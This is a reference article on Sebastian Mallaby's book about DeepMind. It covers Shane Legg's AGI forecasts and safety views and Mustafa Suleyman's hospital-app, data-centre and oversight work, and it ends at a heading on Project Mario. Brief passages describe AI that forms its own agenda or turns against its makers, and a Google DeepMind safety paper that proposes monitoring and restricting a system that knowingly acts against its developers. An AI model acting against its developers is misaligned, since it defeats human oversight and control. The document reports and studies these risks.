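# Sebastian Mallaby's portrayal of DeepMind cofounders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman

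## The book, its sources and DeepMind's three founders

*The Infinity Machine: Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, and the Quest for Superintelligence* is a biography of the British scientist and entrepreneur Demis Hassabis and a history of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory he founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Penguin Press published the book in March 2026. Its author, Sebastian Mallaby, is a journalist who spent thirteen years at The Economist and eight at the Washington Post. He is now a fellow in international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, and has previously written about hedge funds, venture capital and the central banker Alan Greenspan.

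At the launch event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby explained that he chose Hassabis because he could tell the whole story of modern AI through Hassabis's career. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, when the technology could do almost nothing. The book also examines Hassabis's conscience. Mallaby writes, "He wants to do good, but can he be good?" in a passage reprinted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He compares Hassabis with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who created the atom bomb and could not control its use. Mallaby answered "Yes, exactly" when an interviewer on NPR (2026) made the same comparison.

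Legg and Suleyman are both secondary characters in this story, but Suleyman gets more attention. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* describes his portrait as the fullest of any of Hassabis's colleagues. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) includes Legg in a list of gifted collaborators. The publicity text in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine* (2026) mentions Suleyman as an "estranged cofounder" and omits Legg. Neither Mallaby nor his questioners mentioned Legg by name at the launch event. A thin portrait of Legg may mean only that he got on with Hassabis, since a biographer has more use for people who fought with his subject.

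### From the founding to the sale

Hassabis was 34 in the summer of 2010. He had been a chess prodigy, programmed the computer game *Theme Park* at about sixteen, and studied computer science at Cambridge. His games company, Elixir Studios, failed because, as Mallaby tells it, he demanded more of the technology than his engineers could deliver. He then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had written a doctoral thesis on how to define and measure machine intelligence, and in 2009 he had lectured on where the field was heading. He and Hassabis met at University College London.

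Suleyman had no background in science or software. Mallaby described him at the launch as the son of a Syrian taxi driver in north London, whose parents separated and moved abroad when he was about fifteen, leaving him and a younger brother to fend for themselves. He got into Oxford, hated it, left, and set up the Muslim Youth Helpline for young people in distress.

Hassabis brought the plan and was unusually persuasive; his colleagues at Elixir called him the Jedi. Legg brought a theory of what a general machine intelligence would be. Suleyman's contribution is harder to define. Digitopoly's reviewer calls him the right-hand man who "gets things done", and adds that his background and outlook make him an odd fit for that type.

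Money was scarce from the start. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel, a chess player, at a San Francisco conference for AI enthusiasts and caught his interest with a remark about the balance between bishop and knight. The next day he pitched his company at Thiel's house, and he got $2 million in exchange for half of it. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a press account independent of Mallaby, confirms at least the occasion, reporting that Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010. Thiel's firm later stopped investing. Mallaby told his launch audience that the backers wanted to see a product. *Book review*, an essay on LessWrong, a web forum where many people write about AI risk, cites another reason from the book: by late 2012 Thiel found the venture too expensive and too mainstream.

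Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, then about $658 million. Mark Zuckerberg wanted it for Facebook and, according to the LessWrong reviewer, offered more. Hassabis tested him over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those, so Hassabis concluded that he did not grasp how much more AI mattered. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computing power the research would need, and Google had plenty. The LessWrong reviewer notes that Mallaby says little else about why Musk lost, and that other sources conflict on which buyer promised DeepMind more autonomy. Mallaby regards the sale as a British victory because Google went on to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London.

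In Mallaby's spoken version, Hassabis takes each of these steps alone. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) goes further, saying that Google "was buying the man". Legg and Suleyman presumably had plenty to do in those four years, but neither account describes their work.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

DeepMind's founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. The JPT article describes AGI as a program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, uses a stricter definition, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A program that outdid most people at most office work would still not meet that definition if it lacked even one of those capabilities.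 Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg thought it premature to declare AGI achieved. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how to measure progress towards AGI concretely, he called that "a hard question".

Superintelligence, the word in Mallaby's subtitle, means AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all mental tasks. Writers often blur the distinction between it and AGI, which means AI that matches human ability. The Critic's reviewer, for example, describes AGI as a computer that is "infinitely wise".

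An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mallaby told his launch audience that AI might cause disaster in two ways. People with bad intentions might use a powerful system to, for instance, shut down a country's infrastructure, leaving people without power and food. Or the system itself might turn against its makers. Mallaby said he dismissed this second danger for the first couple of years of his research because he thought a smarter system would have no incentive to harm anyone. A crippling cyberattack would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Legg's early warnings concerned existential risks, while the LessWrong reviewer credits Suleyman with steady attention to "medium to large risks".

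### What the evidence can show

Mallaby worked on the book for nearly four years and, by his own guess, spent about thirty-five hours with Hassabis. He also saw internal documents and spoke to about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind, including Legg and Suleyman but not Sam Altman, who runs the rival laboratory OpenAI.

An interview of this sort shows how a participant remembers an event, and often how he would like others to remember it. Documents are more reliable for dates and wording. They matter most for Project Mario, DeepMind's talks with Google from 2015 about independence and oversight, although readers cannot tell from a draft agreement whether the other side ever meant to sign it. Records from the time, such as Legg's 2009 lecture, have the advantage of being made before the speaker knew how things would turn out. Regulators have made findings on DeepMind's use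 of hospital patients' data. They can demand answers that a biographer cannot, but they address only the legal question before them. Reporters do not depend on Hassabis for access, but their accounts of quarrels inside the company often rely on anonymous sources, and readers cannot tell whether such a source was in the room or bore a grudge.

The main difficulty with Mallaby's account of the early years is its reliance on memory, since he began work roughly twelve years after the founding. His story of the Zuckerberg dinner includes what Hassabis was thinking while Zuckerberg talked, so it must come from Hassabis, whom it flatters. Mallaby's own recollections are a little inconsistent too. He told the launch audience that he visited Hassabis "right after" OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared and heard him say that the competition had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn. The LessWrong reviewer, quoting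 the book, puts the remark five months later. The date itself matters little, but if an author can be off by a few months when retelling his own interview, the founders' memories of old disputes with one another deserve at least as much caution.

In return for access, Mallaby let Hassabis read the text and comment on it, while "not promising to change a comma". Hassabis disliked the chapter on his long attempts to take DeepMind out of Google, but Mallaby kept it, which counts in Mallaby's favour. Mallaby reports that Hassabis is "reasonably happy" with the whole book. The question he was answering at the launch was only about Hassabis, and he did not say whether Legg or Suleyman had the same opportunity. It would have mattered for Suleyman, whose own account of leaving DeepMind is sharply at odds with Mallaby's, according to Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain in The Wire's *No, the People Who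 Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*.

### Reviewers on Mallaby's accuracy and sympathies

Reviewers have found little to correct in the book's facts, and their complaints are minor. The LessWrong reviewer calls most of the book "carefully researched" and does not criticise Mallaby's grasp of AI. Mallaby writes "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he means the Future of Humanity Institute, a different organisation, and he dates the beginning of abstract thought too confidently. The Digitopoly review also makes mistakes, calling the book *The Infinite Machine* throughout and dating the sale to Google to 2013.

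Penguin, the British publisher, quotes favourable reviews from the Financial Times, The Times and The Economist in *The Infinity Machine*. Publishers choose which lines to quote, so these are poor evidence that the book is balanced. The reviewers quoted praise the portrait of Hassabis and the storytelling about science, which doesn't help in judging what Mallaby thought of Legg and Suleyman.

Reviewers question Mallaby's impartiality. Mohan and Chain think that his admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy", and that his treatment of Suleyman "has the feel of a case already decided". The Chip Letter's reviewer suspects that Mallaby got a little too close to his subject over many conversations in a north London pub, and finds an earlier book on the field, Cade Metz's *The Genius Makers*, somewhat more balanced. But the same reviewer says Mallaby's book is not a hagiography, pointing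 to its detailed account of how Google and DeepMind failed to exploit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and let OpenAI take the lead.

The Critic's reviewer, the most hostile, complains that Mallaby never lets the possibility that AGI is a deception spoil "the hero's journey". A reader who takes AGI seriously can set that complaint aside, but the reviewer also reports from the book that Suleyman was dismayed at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. Mallaby therefore did include the views of Hassabis's chief critic. Readers have formed quite different impressions of Suleyman. The Chip Letter's reviewer saw a well-intentioned and ultimately tragic figure, while LessWrong's reviewer says the book "significantly raised" a previously lukewarm opinion of him. These reactions make it hard to call the portrait a simple hatchet job, though a sympathetic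 portrait can still be unfair about particular events.

Mallaby has answered the charge of credulity, though not very fully. At the launch he said he believed in Hassabis's concern for safety and then, "lest you think that I kind of swallowed some story he gave me", told an anecdote about a friend, a publisher with no technical training. The friend had met Hassabis through their children's school and advised him to improve his AI by making two systems compete with each other. Hassabis replied that this was a very good idea. Mallaby took the story as proof that Hassabis is a nice guy. It may be, but it has no bearing on whether Hassabis gave a complete account of his dealings with Suleyman. A better defence is that Mallaby interviewed many other people and wrote a chapter that Hassabis did not like.

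### Changes since publication

Digitopoly's reviewer advised people to read the book soon, before its later parts went out of date, and some of it did within months. Mallaby wrote about Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up that post to become the unit's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, including development of Google's Gemini models. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have Hassabis's former title.

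Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as formalising a shift that had already begun, away from management and towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The timing was awkward for Google because its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for its rival Anthropic. At the book launch, Mallaby had called the 2023 merger a success that let Google overtake OpenAI in two and a half years, and said it would probably become a business-school case study.

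Suleyman had left long before and now leads AI at Microsoft. Legg is still at Google DeepMind, as Chief AGI Scientist. Since 16 September 2026 he has also been managing editor of the DeepMind Institute and one of its three directors, with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. The institute publishes essays by Google's own researchers and by outsiders, with a notice that readers should not take them as Google's official view. On its website, Legg's name comes first on the opening essay, ahead of Manyika's and Hassabis's.

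## Shane Legg's AGI forecasts and warnings about safety

By Mallaby's account, Hassabis first bonded with Legg at a lecture Legg gave in 2009. Legg warned that superintelligent machines could form their own agendas and subjugate or annihilate humans. Mallaby concludes that the two men had built safety into DeepMind before the company existed. The story suits Hassabis and presumably rests on memory, but a blogger did write up one of Legg's lectures from that autumn within two days of the event.

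### The lecture

In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, Wood (2009) describes a talk Legg gave to 50 people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. On his last slide, Legg set out what he expected by the early 2020s. Desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Researchers would have worked out powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be trying to build brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But nobody would yet have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning a way to design AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

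This may or may not be the lecture Mallaby describes. The year and subject fit, but Wood does not mention Hassabis, and he writes of "completely unpredictable" results, whereas Mallaby describes machines subjugating people. A talk at the Gatsby Unit, the neuroscience unit at University College London where Legg then worked and where he met Hassabis, fits at least as well. Legg wrote in December 2009 that he had recently spoken there about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns ours. Either way, Mallaby is right that Legg was warning audiences about superintelligence in the year before he helped to found DeepMind.

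### A definition of intelligence with no goals in it

Legg's fear of machines with their own agendas follows fairly directly from his view of intelligence. His doctoral thesis, quoted in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts, whether a person or a program.

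He had worked this out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted what they had in common and turned it into mathematics. The resulting score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. An agent that excels at chess and nothing else scores badly, because chess is one environment among infinitely many.

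The formula doesn't take into account whether the rewards are good for anyone. A machine could score close to the maximum while pursuing something useless or horrible, so on this definition more intelligence does not imply better aims. The definition doesn't support some people's hope that a very clever machine would naturally be kind, which one of Wood's readers argued for under his post. It doesn't show that such a machine would be hostile either.

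Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that behaves as well as any general agent can in an unknown environment. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. By the time of the Birkbeck talk, researchers had a workable approximation that could learn noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man without being given any strategy. Legg is restrained about danger in the abstract, where his listed aims include some "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines and whether they deserve more study. Abstracts seldom convey alarm, so this one may not show how worried he was.

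The thesis also brought Legg to the attention of people who took the singularity seriously. According to One Cerebral's newsletter *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?*, it won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. Legg's contacts may have helped Hassabis reach Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first big investor, who came from similar circles. This is a guess, because Mallaby didn't mention Legg when he told the Thiel story at his launch.

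### The forecast of 2009

Since 1999, Legg had been predicting that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He made the forecast more exact in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), giving 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of the dates he thought possible. He put a 90% chance on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036. The post was online by 8 December 2009, when Fernhout (2009) quoted it in an email to a mailing list with the same title as the post.

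Legg argued first from computing power. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and predicted that they would reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. This was slightly optimistic, since the first machine to pass that mark on the standard test was Frontier, in the United States, in 2022. Legg concluded that computing power would not be the obstacle and that the open question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

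He looked to the brain for those, since it seemed to him "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Each thing neuroscientists learned about it narrowed the search. They already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, but the cortex was much harder to understand, and Legg didn't expect research on it to help for at least five years. He guessed instead that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models (programs that learn the structure of their data well enough to produce more of it) powerful enough to do the cortex's job. This was a good guess, since today's language models are generative models. But engineers built them without first understanding the cortex, and relied far more on computing power than Legg's argument suggests.

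Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, thought the 90% range was much too confident and asked why other people with similar knowledge gave such different dates. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

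Legg's forecast was early even among enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the views of people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median estimate was that AI had an even chance of passing a Turing test, in which it must pass for human in conversation, by 2040.

### Working the forecast through

Legg later specified that his forecast was a log-normal distribution, and on the last day of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving it unchanged. A log-normal curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, which suits a forecast where AGI might come much later than expected but cannot come before the forecast is made. Its peak (the mode) and its average (the mean) determine the whole curve. Legg gave no median for the curve, so the calculation that follows is this reference's own.

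Take the start of 2010 as year zero, because Legg had just published the numbers. The mode is then 15 years away and the mean 18. For a log-normal curve with parameters μ and σ, the mode is e^(μ − σ²) and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the mode gives

18/15 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = ⅔ × ln 1.2 ≈ 0.122 and σ ≈ 0.349.

The median is e^μ, which equals the mode times e^(σ²). It falls about 16.9 years after the start, in late 2026. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.28σ), which is about 1.56, gives the 10% and 90% points, 10.8 and 26.5 years after the start.

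The table compares these dates with the ones Legg gave in 2011, when a LessWrong interviewer asked him directly for percentiles. The third column repeats the calculation starting from 2012, after he had reaffirmed the forecast, which barely changes the dates.

| Chance that AI has reached the milestone | Log-normal from 2010 | Log-normal from 2012 | Legg's 2011 answers | AGI-09 survey (Turing test) |
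|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 | 2021 | 2018 | 2020 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2036 | 2036 | 2050 | 2075 |

The range Legg published in his 2009 post almost exactly matches the shortest stretch of his curve that holds 90% of the probability, which runs from 2018 to 2037. His 2011 answers don't match the curve. He told the interviewer there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2018 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2050, but the curve gives less than 2% and less than 1%. Legg seems to have been fairly sure about the middle of his forecast and much less sure about its width, so the precise curve probably overstated how much he knew.

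Legg gave 2028 as his even-odds date for AGI in the 2011 interview. In 2009, 2028 was his average, and the even-odds date on his curve was a little earlier. Frontier Voices, a site that tracks AI leaders' statements, is therefore slightly wrong to say that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 as early as 2009. TIME reports Legg's recollection that he made the prediction more than two decades ago, but his date then was 2025. The difference is small, and few AI forecasts have changed so little over such a long period.

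### Minimal AGI

In 2023 Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he still expected AGI around 2028. By December 2025 he was dividing AGI into stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his definitions from an interview with Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would follow three to six years later, covers everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond both. AIGazine reports that Legg was also hiring a senior economist to study the economy after AGI.

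Legg's splitting of the term AGI in two is sensible, because he had complained in 2011 that "human level" was vague, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. A sceptic could still object that he has lowered the bar as his date approaches. He wrote of "roughly human level AGI" in 2009 and answered a question about "human-level machine intelligence" in 2011, and neither phrase includes the word "minimal". But most humans don't compose symphonies, so an ordinary person's abilities are a natural reading of the older phrases too.

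By Legg's definition, the forecast comes true if by the end of 2028 one system can do the mental work that ordinary people do, without large gaps. A system that couldn't do things most people find easy, such as learning a new job over a few weeks, wouldn't count. One miss wouldn't discredit a 50% forecast. The 2009 range is a better test, because Legg gave only a 10% chance to all dates outside 2018 to 2036.

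AI's abilities have become very uneven. By December 2026 it had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, the kind of exceptional achievement that Legg reserves for full AGI. It could also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but it still fell short of a competent employee in much everyday office work. A summary of the Fry interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), lists AI's weak points a year earlier as reasoning, visual understanding and continual learning (learning new things after training has ended). Its description of reasoning as a weak point is now out of date.

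Minimal AGI had not clearly arrived by the end of 2025, the year Legg had considered most likely. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, but he too thinks it premature to declare AGI achieved. Still, 2028 looks quite plausible, and Legg deserves a good deal of credit for naming it when most of his colleagues considered the subject disreputable.

Legg also made a smaller prediction that is easier to check. At the end of 2011 he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned some version of each ability, but nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, about three years later than Legg had predicted. It was a single network that could hold a conversation, caption images and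 control a robot arm, but it could not hear.

### How dangerous he thought AGI would be

Legg was much vaguer about danger than about dates. The 2011 interviewer asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly. Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He treated eventual extinction as a separate question, and thought it would probably happen, with technology playing some part. He ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

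Legg was also unsure how quickly events would unfold. He expected the people who understood the first human-level system to scale it up, and the machine to begin improving itself only after that. Progress could then be very fast, or it could stall if each gain in intelligence needed far more computing power than the last. Mallaby depicts Legg warning of annihilation in a lecture. Legg did take that risk seriously, but in his written answers he seems to have thought the theory was too immature for confident predictions.

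### Why he helped to build it

An obvious objection is that if Legg thought AGI might kill everyone, he should not have co-founded a company to build it. DeepMind showed investors and rivals that AGI was a serious commercial goal, which probably brought AGI closer. Legg recognized part of this problem in 2011, when he feared that once mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might panic in secret and begin an arms race.

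Legg answered that refusing to build AGI would not prevent it. In a 2009 blog post about funding, he criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity concerned with AI risk. As he saw it, the institute wanted one centrally coordinated effort to produce a provably safe design, and he thought that relying on a single, heavily constrained project meant almost certain failure. He proposed a kind of venture-capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team got close, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. In an online discussion, Legg said the aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter.

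Legg also doubted that safety research could get far on its own. In 2011 he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers could not make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. He thought some theory was useful, but that most abstract analysis would be shaky until there was something concrete to analyse. One of Wood's readers had made the same point in 2009, and warned that by the time there was something concrete, it might be too late.

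Legg's answer is reasonable if AGI was coming on roughly his schedule anyway. His argument from computing trends suggests that it was, and DeepMind had little influence on those trends. His advice to make the first AGI safe is weaker, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to be first, and several organisations that reason this way will race each other. The plan also needs someone with the authority to tell a leading team to slow down. A venture firm with several teams might have had that authority, but a year later Legg co-founded a single company, which then had to bargain with Google for that authority.

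### Safety and AGI inside DeepMind

Legg's clearest influence on DeepMind's culture was to make AGI respectable to discuss. He and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term, although Frontier Voices notes that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. In 2009 Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the word out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. He told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might come, and what risks it could pose, to see how people reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". He was looking for people who could think comfortably beyond the state of the art, so this sounds like a way of judging recruits.

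Legg may also have shaped DeepMind's research. In 2011 he was asked what would show that human-level AI was about five years away. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it had learned in one game to another. DeepMind first became famous for a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, though it had to learn each one from scratch. Hassabis had designed games since his teens, which could explain the choice of Atari without Legg's influence.

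One Cerebral describes Legg as the leader of DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. He also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025. The paper deals mainly with people misusing a powerful system and with a system knowingly acting against its developers' wishes. For the second danger, it proposes that developers try to train the system to have the right aims and, in case that fails, also monitor it and restrict its access, much as a company would treat an employee it did not trust. In 2011, Legg wanted safety research to wait for a concrete design, and this is the kind of work he had in mind.

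Mallaby's claim that safety was built in from the start is therefore true of the founders' intentions. It is harder to defend as a description of the company's early work, because one founder thought most detailed safety research would have to wait. An employee who joined because AGI did not sound bonkers might have cared about its dangers, or might just have wanted to build it.

Legg largely disappears from Mallaby's story when the founders begin to negotiate with Google. The published excerpt on Project Mario mentions him in only one sentence. Mallaby might have left him out even if he attended every meeting, because an excerpt has limited space and this one focuses on Hassabis and Suleyman. Legg also speaks in public less than most people in his position, and Frontier Voices found only 11 statements by him between 2017 and late 2025. Still, the omission suggests that Mallaby did not see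 him as a driving force in the talks. That is a little surprising, because Legg was already thinking about the dangers of AGI before DeepMind was founded.

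## Suleyman's applied work and the fight over who controls AGI

While Legg worried about what a superintelligent machine might do, Suleyman was more concerned with who would own it and whom it would serve. Mallaby portrays him as passionate about social justice and keen on work that ordinary people would notice. Digitopoly's reviewer writes that Legg talked about radically extending human life and Hassabis about protein folding, while Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they just needed better pagers. He was also the founder most eager to make Google accept outside oversight.

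### Kidneys and cooling towers

Suleyman led DeepMind Applied, which turned the company's research into products. Its best-known product, a phone app called Streams, contained no AI. In 2015 clinicians at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital. The condition has few early symptoms, and its main sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so doctors had to keep checking whether test results were back. Streams applied a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula to each result as it arrived and alerted a specialist's iPhone. The specialist then decided in the app how urgent the case was and followed a set treatment protocol.

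Suleyman and several DeepMind colleagues co-authored both studies that measured the results, which makes the modest findings more believable. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who already had the condition when they reached the emergency department. Staff missed 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) before the app and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. But the share of patients who recovered their kidney function showed no immediate jump. It began to trend upwards at the Royal Free, though not significantly more than at Barnet, a sister hospital without the app.

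*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) also found no effect on recovery among patients who developed the condition in hospital (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.71), but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable benefit or harm. Costs fell by £2,123 per patient compared with Barnet. That figure excludes the cost of the technology, which DeepMind supplied essentially free for the first five years, according to TechCrunch, so a hospital paying full price might have saved much less. The app also came with a specialist team and a treatment protocol, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the app itself. Nurses said Streams saved them two hours a day, Science|Business reports, and that may have been its main benefit.

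Applied also worked on reducing the electricity that Google's data centres use. Jim Gao, a Google data-centre engineer, worked with DeepMind's Richard Evans on an AI system to run the cooling equipment more efficiently. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) gives their result in its title, but the 40% applies only to cooling. Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* says that the system helped one data centre cut its PUE, the ratio of all the electricity a site uses to the electricity its computers use, by 15%.

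This can't be literally true of a typical Google site. Google's average ratio was about 1.12, and cutting that by 15% would put it below 1, which is impossible. The 15% must refer to the overhead, the 0.12 above 1. The saving is then 0.15 × 0.12, or 1.8% of the computers' electricity, which is about 1.6% of the site's total. That is still a lot of money for a company with Google's electricity bill.

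By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly, and DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%. 9to5Google adds that the improvement, measured as the energy needed for each unit of cooling, had grown from 12% over nine months. Google was measuring its own equipment, but the results show a more definite benefit than the kidney studies do. The energy work had only one customer, Google, which became a problem when DeepMind asked for independence.

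### The Royal Free's patient data

DeepMind needed hospital records to build and run Streams. Inside Privacy describes an agreement of 30 September 2015 under which DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial records. These included identifiable information on people treated over the previous five years, most of whom presumably never had a kidney injury.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not told patients enough about the test, and patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to use their records this way. The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' information confidential in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission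 an audit.

The regulator ruled against the hospital trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was the data controller, the party that decides how to use the data. DeepMind was the processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind did accept some blame, admitting that in its "determination to achieve quick impact" it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a big technology company working in health. This admission fits well with Mallaby's portrayal of Suleyman as practical and impatient. In 2018 the law firm Linklaters audited the project and concluded that the trust's use of Streams was now lawful, though it recommended improvements.

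A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. Claims Journal (2024) reports that he lost in the High Court and again on appeal in December 2024. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that the appeal judges did not think every one of the 1.6 million had a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy. The judges were ruling on whether such a varied group could sue together, so the judgment does little to vindicate the original agreement.

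### Why the Independent Review Panel criticised DeepMind

DeepMind announced its Independent Review Panel in February 2016, at the same time as DeepMind Health and well before the ICO's ruling. The company gave nine unpaid outsiders broad access to the health work, did not ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements and paid for any experts they wanted to consult. In return, they had to publish an annual report. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, repeated Suleyman's explanation that the company had picked people "who could be angry and critical".

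The panel's second report, in June 2018, was fairly critical. Mallaby attributes this to the reviewers' desire to prove their independence, but the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) gave other reasons. Its members did not know how DeepMind Health meant to make money, and wondered whether it would earn profits abroad, promote Google's other services or operate as a sort of charity. They did not believe there was a hidden agenda, but thought the public would suspect one, especially after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data.

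The panel also asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if Alphabet gave it different orders or a new chief executive took over. The company's website said that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel accepted that the cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant. It also worried about monopoly, because a hospital that had built its routines around one supplier's system might be unable to leave. DeepMind's use of open technical standards partly reassured the panel.

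Mallaby's reading is plausible as a guess about motive. DeepMind had chosen the original reviewers, and under new rules Suleyman, as head of Applied AI, would have the final say on appointments. The reviewers were also about to receive £6,157 a year. That gave them some reason to show they were independent. But they also praised DeepMind generously, calling it a leader in involving the public and saying it set a high standard compared with most suppliers of health technology. If they had mainly wanted to look tough, they would probably have left much of that out.

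Mallaby underrates the panel's main concern, which also proved justified within five months. In November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of their data, and the contracts still restricted its use, so the move did not in itself expose anyone's records. But it did end the panel, whose outside members could scrutinise DeepMind Health only because DeepMind had chosen to let them.

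### Project Mario

Hassabis and Suleyman had been asking much the same question about AGI since 2015, in the talks with Google that DeepMind code-named Project Mario. Mallaby describes the talks in an excerpt that Colossus magazine published in March 2026.

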